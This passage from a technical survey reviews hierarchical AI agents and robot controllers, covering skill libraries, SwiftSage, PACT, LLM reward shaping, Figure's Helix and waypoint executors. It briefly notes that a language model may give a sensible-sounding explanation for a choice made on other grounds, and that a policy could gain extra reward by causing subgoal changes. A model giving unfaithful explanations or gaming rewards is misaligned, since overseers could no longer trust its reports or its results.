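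Good skills in a library help only if the agent can find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 SkillsBench tasks and found that skills helped less when agents had to pick out the useful ones themselves, including from a collection of 34,000. Voyager's 96.5% retrieval score came from a much smaller library of skills for a single game.

### Removing a bad skill

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, found that deleting an agent's bad skills recovered little of the performance lost to them. Their agent did computer-terminal tasks in five rounds and turned its experience into written skills after each round. When it kept every skill, performance peaked in the third round and then fell almost to its first-round level. Deleting the skills that had caused the drop recovered only 17% of the loss. The agent had written later skills with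 the bad ones in its prompt, and some of the later skills repeated the same mistakes.

The team got better results by testing each skill before the agent could use it. A skill had to have the right format, do no harm when the agent replayed other tasks with it, and pass a review by a language model. The software then kept only the skills that improved results when combined. With these checks, performance rose in every round and finished 10 points above the best round without them, using a library about a fifth of the size. Only 25 tasks were left for the final test, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Shang and colleagues point out that Voyager checks a skill only on the task it was written for.

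Such faults are easier to trace in Voyager than in a library of written advice. Voyager's skills are programs that call one another, so a person can search the code for every skill that depends on `craftWoodenPlanks`. Written advice contains no such links, and existing libraries don't record which skills were in the prompt when the agent wrote a new one.

Even a complete clean-up of the library might not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that the records of past runs remain, including runs that followed a bad rule, and an agent that learns from those records may write the same rule again. Their evidence for this cycle is correlational. In most settings, rules with a harmful ancestor were more often harmful themselves. They also tested a design that keeps the raw records, writes fresh advice for each task and discards it afterwards. This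 design beat storing the advice in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 points.

Stored skills can still help. In the same paper, having GPT-5.5 vet each new lesson before storage raised success on a simulated shopping task from 38.7% to 46.0%. Regular maintenance can also help. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), another survey, cites a system that completed 79.5% of simulated household tasks when its library was maintained and 71.9% when it wasn't. But because deletion recovered so little for Shang and colleagues, vetting lessons before storage looks more important than maintaining the library afterward.

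### Skills that go stale

A skill that was correct when it entered the library can also become wrong later, because a program or web service it relies on has changed. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts a skill's assumptions about these programs and services and checks whether they still hold. On known cases, the tool found 76% of the outdated skills, and everything it flagged was outdated.

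An agent that finds an outdated skill must also update it. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tests whether agents can update skills after a new software release, a change that may produce no error message. The benchmark covers 1,158 skills, and the best of six agents achieved an F1 score of 69.7%, according to the review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). These agents had the official list of changes, which an agent in ordinary use might not have.

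For robots, the equivalent of a new release might be a different camera or gripper. Lessons from earlier episodes can help a robot planner, as LITEN's notes did, but nobody seems to have measured how long a robot's stored programs stay useful. None of the reviewed robot studies made a controlled change to the camera, the robot or its basic commands and then reported what share of the stored code still worked.

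## SwiftSage and PACT: a fast policy that hands over to a language model

In SayCan and Voyager, a language model decides what to do at every step. SwiftSage and PACT instead let a small, fast policy act by default, and a language model takes over when the policy seems to need help. This saves time and money because most steps in a familiar task are easy. The hard part is detecting the difficult steps, especially if the only warning has to come from the policy itself.

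### SwiftSage

*SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The agent types commands, and the game replies with a description of what happened. In one task, the agent has to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity, so it collects a battery and a light bulb, builds a circuit and reports the result. Some obstacles are random. For example, the stove may be broken, so the agent has to find another way to heat things.

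The fast part, Swift, is a very small language model (770 million parameters) trained to imitate a hand-written program that solves each task in as few moves as possible. That program makes no mistakes, so its records contain no examples of recovering from one. When a stove is broken, for example, Swift tends to repeat useless commands.

The slow part, Sage, is GPT-4. It takes over when any of these conditions holds:

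- the last five steps have earned no points;
- Swift's next command isn't valid in the current situation;
- Swift is about to do something critical, such as giving the final answer of an experiment;
- the game's reply suggests a problem, for instance because it contains "cannot".

GPT-4 then answers five questions about the objects it needs, the subgoals, the progress so far and any mistakes to fix. A second call turns the next subgoal into a list of about five commands. Swift takes over again when the list is empty or when two commands in a row fail.

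SwiftSage scored an average of 84.7 out of 100 over 30 task types, while Swift alone scored 49.2. ReAct, a method in which GPT-4 reasons and then picks one action at a time, scored 36.4 and processed more than twice as much text per action. This comparison is a little unfair because Swift had trained on about 62,000 actions from these task types, while ReAct was given only one or two worked examples. The gap between SwiftSage and Swift alone is better evidence that handing over to the language model helps.

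Handing over to the language model doesn't always help, though. When Lin and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, SwiftSage still scored higher overall than Swift alone (62.2 against 49.2), but it scored lower on short tasks (72.8 against 78.7).

The first condition also relies on ScienceWorld's points for partial progress, which let the software detect that Swift is stuck. Most agents, such as kitchen robots, get no running score.

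### How PACT plans, checks and commits

PACT, short for "Plan, Align, Commit, Think", uses the policy's uncertainty instead of a score. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tests it on FrozenLake, a game played on a grid of ice with holes. The agent starts in one corner and earns 1 point for reaching the opposite one. Falling into a hole ends the game with no points. On slippery maps, the agent sometimes slides in a direction it didn't choose.

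The policy is a small neural network trained on 100 maps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The planner is a two-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3.5.

To measure uncertainty, the software runs the policy network several times on the same position, each time with a random fifth of its internal units switched off. If the runs disagree, the position is probably unlike those in training. With o for the observation, N for the number of runs, pᵢ(a | o) for the probability that run i gives to move a, and p̄ for the average over all runs, the uncertainty is:

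U(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a | o) log [pᵢ(a | o) / p̄(a | o)]

If half the runs are certain that the agent should go left and the other half are certain that it should go down, U is log 2, or about 0.69. If every run gives the two moves equal probability, U is 0, because the runs agree even though none favours either move. The average U on a separate set of maps was about 0.09, so the team set the threshold slightly higher, at 0.1.

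At the start of a game, the policy begins to move while the language model writes a route from the first square, one move at a time. After each move the model writes, a hand-written simulator works out the new position. The next prompt includes that position and a list of the moves that would lead into a hole or off the edge.

The software then simulates the whole route to check that every move is possible, that none ends in a hole and that the route reaches the goal. If the check fails, the language model receives a description of the fault, such as "Step 5: action DOWN leads to (4, 2)", and tries to repair the route. If the repair also fails, the model plans again.

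By the time a route passes, the agent has usually moved away from the route's first square. In the "align" step, the language model therefore guides it, one move at a time, to the nearest reachable square on the route. The agent then commits to the route, following it instead of the policy. If it strays from the route, the language model guides it back or makes a new plan.

A finished route takes over from the policy even if the policy is confident. The uncertainty threshold only determines whether the agent stops to wait for a route that isn't ready yet. If no route arrives within a time limit, the policy resumes despite its uncertainty.

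Committing to a plan is meant to keep the agent from dithering. If it asks for advice separately at each step, it may be told to pass a hole on the left and then, one step later, on the right. A good route may also begin by moving away from the goal, and a policy that could overrule single moves might undo the detour. The drawback is that the agent may carry on with a plan after the world has changed, as Gat described in early robots. This is mostly not a problem in FrozenLake, because the holes don't move.

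### What the FrozenLake results show

Gavenski and colleagues compared PACT with its two parts and with two other ways of combining them. One was a version of SayCan adapted to the game. The other was an earlier system, ASK, which consults a language model about a single move whenever the policy is uncertain (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026, *When to ASK*). The table shows the share of games each agent won.

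| Agent | 6×6 map | 6×6 map, slippery | 8×8 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Policy alone | 93% | 64% | 79% |
| Language model alone | 47% | 47% | 42% |
| SayCan, adapted | 88% | 53% | 62% |
| ASK | 89% | 63% | 74% |

PACT used the language model for 28% of its moves on the plain 6×6 map, 58% on the slippery one and 81% on the 8×8 map, so on the largest map it relied mostly on the planner rather than the fast policy.

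The paper attributes PACT's lead to the way it commits to its routes. On the slippery map, the adapted SayCan used the language model about as often as PACT did (60% of moves) but won far fewer games. This gives some support to that explanation, but PACT also had a simulator and a route checker. The team didn't test a version that checked its routes without committing to them, so the experiment can't show how much of the lead came from commitment and how much from checking.

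The slippery-map figure may also be a copying error, because PACT's reward and game length there, including the spreads, are identical to those of the policy alone on the plain map. The results are also hard to believe, since the shortest route across a 6×6 map takes 10 moves and the reported average is 9.5. PACT would have had to win 93% of its games with almost no detours, even though the ice made it replan nearly three times per game.

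A bigger limitation is that FrozenLake doesn't need a language model. The simulator has the full map, so a standard search algorithm could find the shortest safe route across the 64 squares almost instantly. Gavenski and colleagues didn't compare against one. Their prompts also listed the unsafe moves. The paper doesn't report the number of test games or how often the ice made the agent slip.

The test supports the idea that a poor planner can be useful when a quick, reliable check rejects its bad plans. The language model won fewer than half its games alone, but the agent that followed its checked routes won every game on the 8×8 map. A similar check is much harder to build for a kitchen, because nobody has a simulator that predicts whether a wet glass will slip.

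### When should the policy hand over?

A simple rule for handing over follows from comparing expected values. Let V be the value of success, p the policy's chance of success, q the planner's chance, and c the cost of the delay in the same units as V. Leaving the policy in charge is worth pV on average, and calling the planner is worth qV − c. The agent should call the planner when the second number is larger:

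(q − p)V > c, or equivalently p < q − c/V

The agent should call the planner when the planner's added chance of success, times the value of success, is greater than the loss from the delay. If success is worth 10, the delay loses 1 and the planner succeeds 90% of the time, calling the planner is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The agent should therefore call it whenever the policy's chance of success is below 80%. At 60%, the policy is worth only 6. At 85%, it is worth 8.5, so the agent should let the policy act.

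The rule helps explain the results above. On short ScienceWorld tasks, GPT-3.5 probably had a lower chance of success than Swift, in which case calling GPT-3.5 would be a mistake even if it cost nothing. Calling PACT's language model without the checks would also be a mistake on the map where it won 47% of games on its own and the policy won 93%. PACT's checks make the call worthwhile by raising q.

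ASK has no such check, and its results depend heavily on the language model. Monteiro and colleagues found no real gain on maps of the size the policy had trained on, and a model with three billion parameters lowered the win rate on 8×8 maps from 79% to 71%. When they used the 8×8 policy on 4×4 maps, it won no games alone, but ASK won 95% with models of 32 billion parameters or more. However, ASK consulted the language model at every step on the small maps, so that result provides little evidence about when to consult it.

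Better evidence comes from ReDAct, in which a small language model passes a decision to a large one when its uncertainty exceeds a calibrated threshold. According to *System Switch* (2026), ReDAct matched the large model's performance on two sets of simulated tasks while sending it only about 15% of decisions.

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) points out that planning, besides causing delay, requires the model to generate more text, and that changing plans too often makes the agent's behavior unstable. In the paper's tests, a language model did best when it made a new plan every few steps, and worse when it planned at every step or never. When searching a network of connected points, the agent that planned at every step also retraced its path the most. These results support PACT's case for sticking to a plan, and unlike the FrozenLake comparison, these tests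 varied only how often the agent planned.

Models prompted to plan "only when necessary" often planned at every step or not at all, so Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller model to decide when to plan. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) takes a similar approach with robots, using reinforcement learning to train a switch between a fast controller and a slow one. A trained switch doesn't need separate estimates of p, q and c, but it may choose badly in situations unlike those it was trained on.

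### When the policy is confidently wrong

The rule requires the policy's true chance of success, but the agent has only an estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.95 and the true chance is 0.3. The agent leaves the policy in charge because the policy's estimated value of 9.5 is higher than the planner's 8, but the policy is really worth 3. The agent loses 5 points on average and can't tell at the time that it chose wrongly.

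*ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. An agent learns to reach a door, and then somebody moves it. The agent sees only the squares near it, and they look familiar, so it heads confidently for the wrong place. PACT's uncertainty measure could miss this too, because all its runs use the same trained network with a few units missing and can all produce the same wrong move.

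SwiftSage has some protection because its first condition depends on results instead of confidence. After five steps without points, GPT-4 takes over however sure Swift is. For similar reasons, some robot systems return control to the planner on a timer or after a success check. Waiting five steps is too long if the first wrong move ends in a hole, so a separate condition for critical actions is useful. PACT is vulnerable only until its route is ready, because the route then replaces the policy regardless of confidence.

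Calling the language model at the right moment doesn't help if the model gets too little information. In *ASK in the Dark*, the original ASK prompt contained only what the agent could currently see, and the language model almost never changed the policy's move. The team then added a map of the explored area and a history of recent moves, and let the model reason briefly. In a game where the agent must find a goal in one of four rooms, the success rate rose from 53% for the policy alone to 70%. But a slightly larger language model playing alone reached 69%, so the main benefit of combining them on that task was fewer calls to the language model. In a second game, with a key and a locked door, success rose from 89% to 93%, a difference of four games out of 100.

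### Games that don't wait

FrozenLake and ScienceWorld pause while the agent thinks, so neither shows how much a delay hurts performance. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, used three games that continue while the agent thinks: crossing a busy road, playing Snake and cooking with a partner. They compared a reactive agent that answers within each time step, a planner that may think for several steps, and AgileThinker, which combines the two. Each agent played 32 times per setting, with scores from 0 to 1.

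AgileThinker keeps its planner thinking continuously instead of handing control from one model to another. Shortly before each move, a faster model reads the planner's unfinished reasoning, looks at the latest state of the game and chooses the move. In Snake, for example, the planner may have worked out that the nearest apple leads into a trap, and the fast model can use that warning before the plan is finished.

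As the games got harder, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. As the time per step got shorter, the planner's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 because it was acting on positions that no longer existed, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. In the easiest settings, AgileThinker did no better than the stronger of the other two agents.

*Hybrid LLM-Augmented RL Agents for Complex Sequential Decision Tasks* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), a more recent comparison of the same three kinds of agent, isn't usable as evidence. It reports a large lead for the combined agent, but describes the numbers in its main table as "realistic values inspired by benchmarks".

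### Shaping the reward with a language model

A language model can also help train a policy by adding to its reward. In FrozenLake, an untrained policy gets no reward until it happens to reach the goal. A language model could score each position for progress, and the training program could give the policy extra reward when its score improves.

A careless bonus teaches the wrong lesson. If the policy earns 0.1 for each step towards a key and loses nothing for stepping back, it can earn more by pacing back and forth than by picking up the key. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this by also charging for the step back. Let Φ(s), the potential, be the language model's score for situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward:

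F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of bonus doesn't change which policy is best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the result to scores from a language model.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over a run of T steps, discounting each one:

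[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the two end terms remain. Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy. If the task goes on forever and the scores are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best even if the language model's scores are nonsense, though bad scores can still make learning much slower.

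If the task ends, Φ also has to be zero in every final state. Suppose an agent can leave a room in one step by a good exit worth 1 or a bad exit worth 0, and γ is 0.9. If the language model scores the bad exit 2 and the good exit 0, the leftover term γΦ adds 1.8 to the bad exit, so the agent gets more reward for taking it than for taking the good one.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a small task with three states and four sets of scores, some many times larger than the real reward. The best policy was the same each time, but in one check the leftover term didn't vanish. With a score of 1 in every state, including the final one, the value of the best policy fell from 0.9 to 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the leftover term, γ²Φ(s₂). It didn't change the best policy here, but with other scores it could, as in the example with two exits.

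Another gap appears when the subgoal changes. The language model scores a situation relative to the current subgoal, and the paper's formula uses the old subgoal in both terms. If the agent picks up the key, the new situation might score 1 for "pick up the key" but only 0.2 for the next subgoal, "open the door". The formula then adds 1 when the agent reaches that situation but subtracts only 0.2 when it leaves, so the terms no longer cancel. A policy could gain extra reward by causing more changes of subgoal. Scoring the new situation against the new subgoal fixes this.

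The paper doesn't test whether shaping helps a policy learn. In its only learning experiment, a game with a key and a locked door, the team switched shaping off because running the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their computers. The policy received only the language model's subgoals and succeeded in 9.3% of games, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary policy. The difference could be chance, because each policy had only three runs and far too little training.

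The logs show that the agent never advanced past its first subgoal in any run. The language model wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", while the program that checked for completion looked for phrases such as "unlock the door". No subgoal could count as done, even though the planner and the policy each ran without an error.

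## Helix: a slow model steering a fast one through a vector of numbers

In Helix, which controls the humanoid robots of the Californian company Figure, the planner sends the controller a latent vector instead of words. This avoids the kind of mismatched wording that stalled the agent in the key-and-door game. It is also quick and lets Figure train both parts as one network, but people can't read the planner's instructions.

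### Two models at two speeds

*Helix*, Figure's February 2025 description of the system, calls the slow part System 2 and the fast part System 1, after psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking. System 2 is a VLM with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), already trained on internet data. It takes in a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a command in ordinary language. Seven to nine times a second, it turns these into a single latent vector and writes it to memory that both parts share.

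System 1 is nearly ninety times smaller, with 80 million parameters. It runs 200 times a second. Each time, it takes the latest image and body positions, plus whatever vector is in the shared memory, and outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head.

In Helix, System 1 always moves the robot and System 2 only changes the goal of the movement, whereas in SwiftSage and PACT control switches between components. The closest thing Helix has to a trigger is an extra System 1 output that estimates how much of the task is complete, which makes it easier to run several behaviours in a row. This estimate meets Gat's rule that controllers should detect their own failures only to a small extent. It might stop rising after the robot drops a cup, but Figure doesn't report how accurate it is, and System 1 has no output that signals failure.

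In demonstrations from early 2025, a robot asked to "pick up the desert item" chose a toy cactus and picked it up with the nearer hand. Two robots running the same network put away groceries that neither had handled before. Figure also describes tests with thousands of unfamiliar objects but gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how often Helix failed.

### Training the two parts together

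Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating the robots remotely. The recordings had no commands attached, so Figure used another VLM to generate, for each clip, an instruction that might have led to the robot's actions.

During training, the software compares the movement that System 1 outputs with the one the operator made. It then works backwards from System 1 through the latent vector into System 2, calculating how each parameter in both systems contributed to the error and adjusting that parameter slightly. If System 1 makes mistakes with handles because the vector contains too little information about them, these adjustments change System 2 until the vector contains more. Engineers don't decide what the numbers in the vector mean, and the numbers may not have meanings that can be put into words.

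Figure says one advantage of Helix is that engineers can work on the two systems separately. This is true of designing them, but less so once they have been trained together, because a new System 2 would produce vectors that the old System 1 had not been trained on. At least one of them would then need more training. By contrast, Google's team could replace SayCan's language model without changing the robot's skills.

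### Acting on old information

System 1 outputs 22 to 29 sets of movement targets for each vector (200 ÷ 9 and 200 ÷ 7). If a cup slides along a counter at half a metre per second, it travels 6 to 7 cm between vectors, which is nearly its width. System 1 adjusts its movement every 5 milliseconds, during which the cup moves only 2.5 mm.

The vector is also out of date when it arrives. If System 2 spends its whole cycle processing one image, the new vector reflects the scene as it was 0.11 to 0.14 seconds earlier. That information is twice as old by the time the next vector replaces it, and by then the cup could be 11 to 14 cm from its position in System 2's image.

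Recorded demonstrations don't have this delay. If both parts trained on the same moment of a recording, System 1 could learn to take the cup's position from the vector, but on the real robot that position would be out of date. Figure therefore trained System 2 on input that was older than System 1's by about as much as it would be on the robot. System 1 then presumably learns to use the vector to identify which object to grasp and its own camera image to locate it.

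A time shift set in advance can't cover every delay, though. If System 2 slows down, its vectors will be older than the ones System 1 was trained on. If System 2 stops, System 1 can keep acting on the last vector, and Figure doesn't describe a check that would prevent this.

A robot can also wait for each new plan, which avoids most of the problem but wastes time. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much time is lost. They adapted π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, so that a two-billion-parameter language model plans waypoints and a smaller network, the executor, produces the movements. Each waypoint specifies a target arm position, a gripper setting and the number of movements to make.

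The planner at first generated one value at a time. In simulation, a plan could have seven waypoints of eight values each, which took 57 passes through the language model, one to process the inputs and 56 to generate the values. A real two-armed robot needed 17 values per waypoint, which raised the total to 120 passes. Planning took 1.09 seconds on that robot, and the executor brought the total time to about 1.27 seconds. The robot then moved for roughly half a second before it needed another plan, so its arms were motionless 71% of the time.

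Xie and colleagues changed the planner to produce a whole waypoint in each pass, which cut both totals to eight. Planning time fell to 0.125 seconds, and the arms now moved 66% of the time. The average success rate in simulation fell from 96.7% to 95.9%. The old planner did not mark the end of any of its 497 plans on the robot, while the new one recognised 61% of the true endings in a separate test.

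Helix's planner probably needs only one pass per update, because it outputs a single vector. The fast model also keeps acting while the planner runs, much as AgileThinker's fast model kept playing while its planner was still running.

### Helix 02: a third layer for balance

The first Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a version that also controls the legs. This is harder because lifting a stack of plates changes the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. System 1 now sets targets for every joint, using touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms as well as the head cameras. A new layer, System 0, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second, or five times for each set of targets.

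System 0 is a network of 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. Figure trained it in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human movement while staying upright, and the robot's movements look more natural as a result. But the network is harder to check than the code. Engineers can read code line by line and run a model checker on parts of it, as Havelund and colleagues did with Remote Agent, and neither is practical with 10 million learned parameters. The joint targets System 0 receives are at least easier to interpret than the vector System 2 produces, because each target is an angle and an engineer can tell from it whether the robot was told to bend its knee.

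In the main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen without help. The task took four minutes and 61 actions, and the robot closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. System 2 still sends System 1 latent vectors, now for commands as broad as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". If the robot had gone to the fridge instead, an engineer could have seen the mistake in its motion, but couldn't have told from the vector whether System 2 or System 1 had caused it.

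### Helix 2.5: thirty unfamiliar homes

Earlier versions of Helix trained on data from the places where they would work (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). For Helix 2.5, released in September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, described the goal as "doing work in unseen places".

The new model first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human activity, to which more than 90,000 people contribute each week. Figure had already tried a narrower version of this idea in *Project Go-Big*, where a robot learned to navigate from human video alone.

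*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, gives the results for each chore and the results of a version not trained on Index.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
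| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

A trial counted as a failure if even one toy was left on the floor or if a person had to step in for safety. If every toy were equally hard to collect and the outcomes were independent, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 would mean about a 94% chance for each one, since 0.94^14 is about 0.4.

The robot had practised all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. Each chore also had its own fine-tuned version of the model, whereas the first Helix used a single network for everything.

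The two versions in the table had the same design and practice data, but the one without Index started from random numbers, so it also lacked the internet training that System 2 had in 2025. The comparison therefore shows that Index is much better than no earlier training, but not whether it is better than internet data. A separate comparison bears slightly on that question. According to Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, with half as much practice data, Helix 2.5 did about as well as a Helix 02 model on the same task, even though the older model's data came from the place where Figure tested it.

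GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports scepticism from competitors, including Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics and says that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. GeekPark warns against comparing this directly with Figure's 62%, because Figure's robot had to fold four towels to score one success. By the same rough arithmetic as for the toys, 62% for four towels is about 89% per towel, which is closer to Sunday's rate but still below it.

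It isn't clear whether Helix 2.5 still has separate slow and fast models. Fox and Tencent Tech describe its training and tests without mentioning System 1 or System 2. Helix 02 started from a VLM trained on the internet, but Helix 2.5 learned from Index alone. A model that does only one chore also has less need for a planner to interpret commands. The 56% figure is therefore weak evidence about the two-speed design, even if it shows something about human data.

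### What different interfaces can carry

A latent vector is one of several ways for a planner to direct a controller. The table compares it with four others, assuming each is built in the usual way.

| Interface | What it can carry | Can the parts train together? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | Whatever training made useful, including details that are hard to name | Yes, corrections pass straight through it | No |
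| Words | Goals, order, conditions and exceptions, but exact positions only clumsily | Usually trained separately | Yes |
| Marked-up image | A place or a path in the camera's view, without depth or force | Usually trained separately | Yes, at a glance |
| Pixel goal with written reasons | One target point, plus an explanation | Usually trained separately | Yes, but the controller may get only the point |
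| Waypoint | Position, gripper setting and timing | Yes, if both parts belong to one network | Yes, once software draws it on a picture of the robot |

Suppose a robot has to pick up a full cup of coffee by its handle. The instruction "Pick up the cup by the handle and don't spill it" conveys the goal and the warning, but the controller has to find the handle itself. A dot on the camera image shows where the handle is but leaves out the warning. A waypoint can set the gripper's height and angle and allow enough time for a slow lift, but it doesn't include the reason for going slowly. A vector could in principle carry all of this, but it might leave out the warning if the training data contained few full cups.

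A planner and controller that communicate in words are hard to train together. A small change inside the planner usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the software can't calculate which small adjustment would have improved the movement. Developers therefore tend to train the controller on pairs of instructions and movements, and to leave the planner alone or train it separately. The controller then has to work with whatever instructions the planner produces, and further training on a few tasks can make it less responsive to wording. An advantage of using words is that an engineer can type an instruction by hand to check whether the controller follows it, which helps in finding the faulty part. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics directs its robots in words.

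A planner can also guide a controller with marks or points on an image, a format between words and vectors. The planner in the HAMSTER system draws a path across the camera image, and a separate controller follows it. HAMSTER's developers traced some of its failures to the controller straying from the path, according to a survey of such designs by Xie and colleagues. A later version added depth, because a line on a flat image doesn't show how far away an object is.

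A planner's written reasons may not explain why the robot moved as it did. For example, a planner might output a point on the left of the image and add "the sponge is behind the kettle". If the controller receives only the point, the sentence doesn't affect the movement. The sentence may not even be why the planner chose that point, because a language model can produce a sensible explanation for a choice it made on other grounds.

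### An executor that ignored its waypoints

Even a controller that receives a readable plan may not use it. Xie and colleagues tested this on their waypoint system by changing the plan and measuring whether the movements changed.

There was reason to suspect that the executor might ignore the waypoint. Besides the waypoint, the executor received the planner's internal representation of the camera images and the instruction. Each scene in the training demonstrations had only one endpoint, so the executor could learn the right movement from the image and the instruction alone. Training penalised wrong movements but didn't penalise the executor for ignoring the waypoint.

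In the first test, the team kept the images, the instruction and the arm's position the same and replaced the waypoint's endpoint with the arm's current position. Taken literally, the plan now told the arm to stay where it was. To judge whether the resulting change was large, they needed something to compare it with. The executor starts from random noise and refines it into a movement, so its output varies a little even when nothing else changes. They divided one change by the other:

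S = median ‖π(q′; ε) − π(q; ε)‖ / median ‖π(q; ε′) − π(q; ε)‖

Here π is the executor's movement, q is the original endpoint, q′ is the altered one, and ε and ε′ are two different draws of noise. If S is 100%, changing the endpoint alters the movement as much as drawing new noise does.

Over 64 stretches of movement, S was 0.6%. Swapping the main camera image gave 281%, swapping the instruction gave 158%, and lengthening the waypoint's duration by four steps gave 19%. The executor therefore responded to the timing in the plan but almost completely ignored the destination.

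The second test measured whether this affected task success. The team ran 500 trials on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated household tasks with several steps, once with normal plans and once with every endpoint erased. The success rate was 91.0% with the endpoints and did not drop without them. The planner still had some use, since the erased plans kept the gripper settings and durations. But someone watching the endpoints on a screen would have learned almost nothing about what moved the arm.

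Xie and colleagues tried to make the endpoint harder to ignore by feeding it into every layer of the executor, but the success rate fell to 15%, and every failed trial ran out of time. The arm followed the endpoint too closely. In a demonstration, the distance to the endpoint is roughly the sum of the movements the executor has to produce. If the endpoint is 10 cm away and ten steps remain, ten movements of 1 cm will be nearly right, and the executor can produce them without using the camera. On a new attempt, an executor that has learned this shortcut doesn't use the camera to correct its movement when the waypoint is slightly off.

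Their working repair, *normalized goal modulation*, still feeds the endpoint into every layer but limits how much the executor can rely on it:

- The endpoint affects the early, rough stage of refining a movement, and its extra route closes before the final adjustments, which depend more on the camera.
- During training, the software adds random error to the endpoint, so the executor learns to treat it as approximate.
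- In 15% of training examples, the software removes the endpoint altogether, so the executor also learns to manage without it.

| Executor | Effect of erasing the endpoint (S) | Response to a new image, compared with the original | Success | Drop in success when the endpoints are erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Endpoint in every layer, no limits | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
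| Endpoint in every layer, with limits | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The middle version used the slower planner, but that is unlikely to explain a drop this large, because the same planner scored 92.2% with the original executor. A high S alone doesn't show that an executor works well, since the repaired version responds to the plan far less than the middle version but performs far better.

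The evidence for the repair is good but limited. The team trained each version only once and ran the erasure tests only in simulation. On the real two-armed robot, the system succeeded in 51 of 60 trials with the repair and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The repair also has a drawback. With erased endpoints, the repaired system succeeded 88.8% of the time, slightly less often than the original, which hadn't been using them. Following the plan helps when the plan is right, but it also exposes the executor to the planner's mistakes. The original avoided those mistakes by ignoring the waypoint, which made most of the planner's work pointless. Xie and colleagues didn't test waypoints that lead to the wrong object, which might do more damage than missing ones.

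These results also matter for finding the cause of a failure. Suppose the arm knocks over a glass, and the trace contains a waypoint on the far side of it. With the original executor, the arm would almost certainly have made the same movement whatever the endpoint was, so the waypoint doesn't establish that the planner sent the arm through the glass. A readable plan is evidence only of what the planner produced. Finding out whether the executor followed it requires changing the plan and running the executor again.

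Helix may be less prone to this fault because its controller, System 1, gets images and body positions but no command. It must therefore rely on System 2's vector to pick the right one of two cups. In scenes with only one sensible action, it could still learn to act without the vector. Figure's engineers could test this as Xie and colleagues did, by swapping in a vector from a different command and measuring how much the movement changes. Neither *Helix* nor *Introducing Helix 02* reports such a test.

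## Gemini Robotics: a planner that gives a robot its orders in words

Like Helix, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics pairs a planner with a learned controller, but its planner sends instructions as words instead of a latent vector. That makes it easier to tell which model failed, and Google's team has published a breakdown of failures by cause.

### Sorting the rubbish

Version 1.5, from September 2025, has two models. The planner and orchestrator, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, is a VLM that Google trained further on "embodied reasoning", meaning reasoning about physical scenes and tasks. It calls the controller, a VLA named Gemini Robotics 1.5, as a tool, just as it calls a web search.

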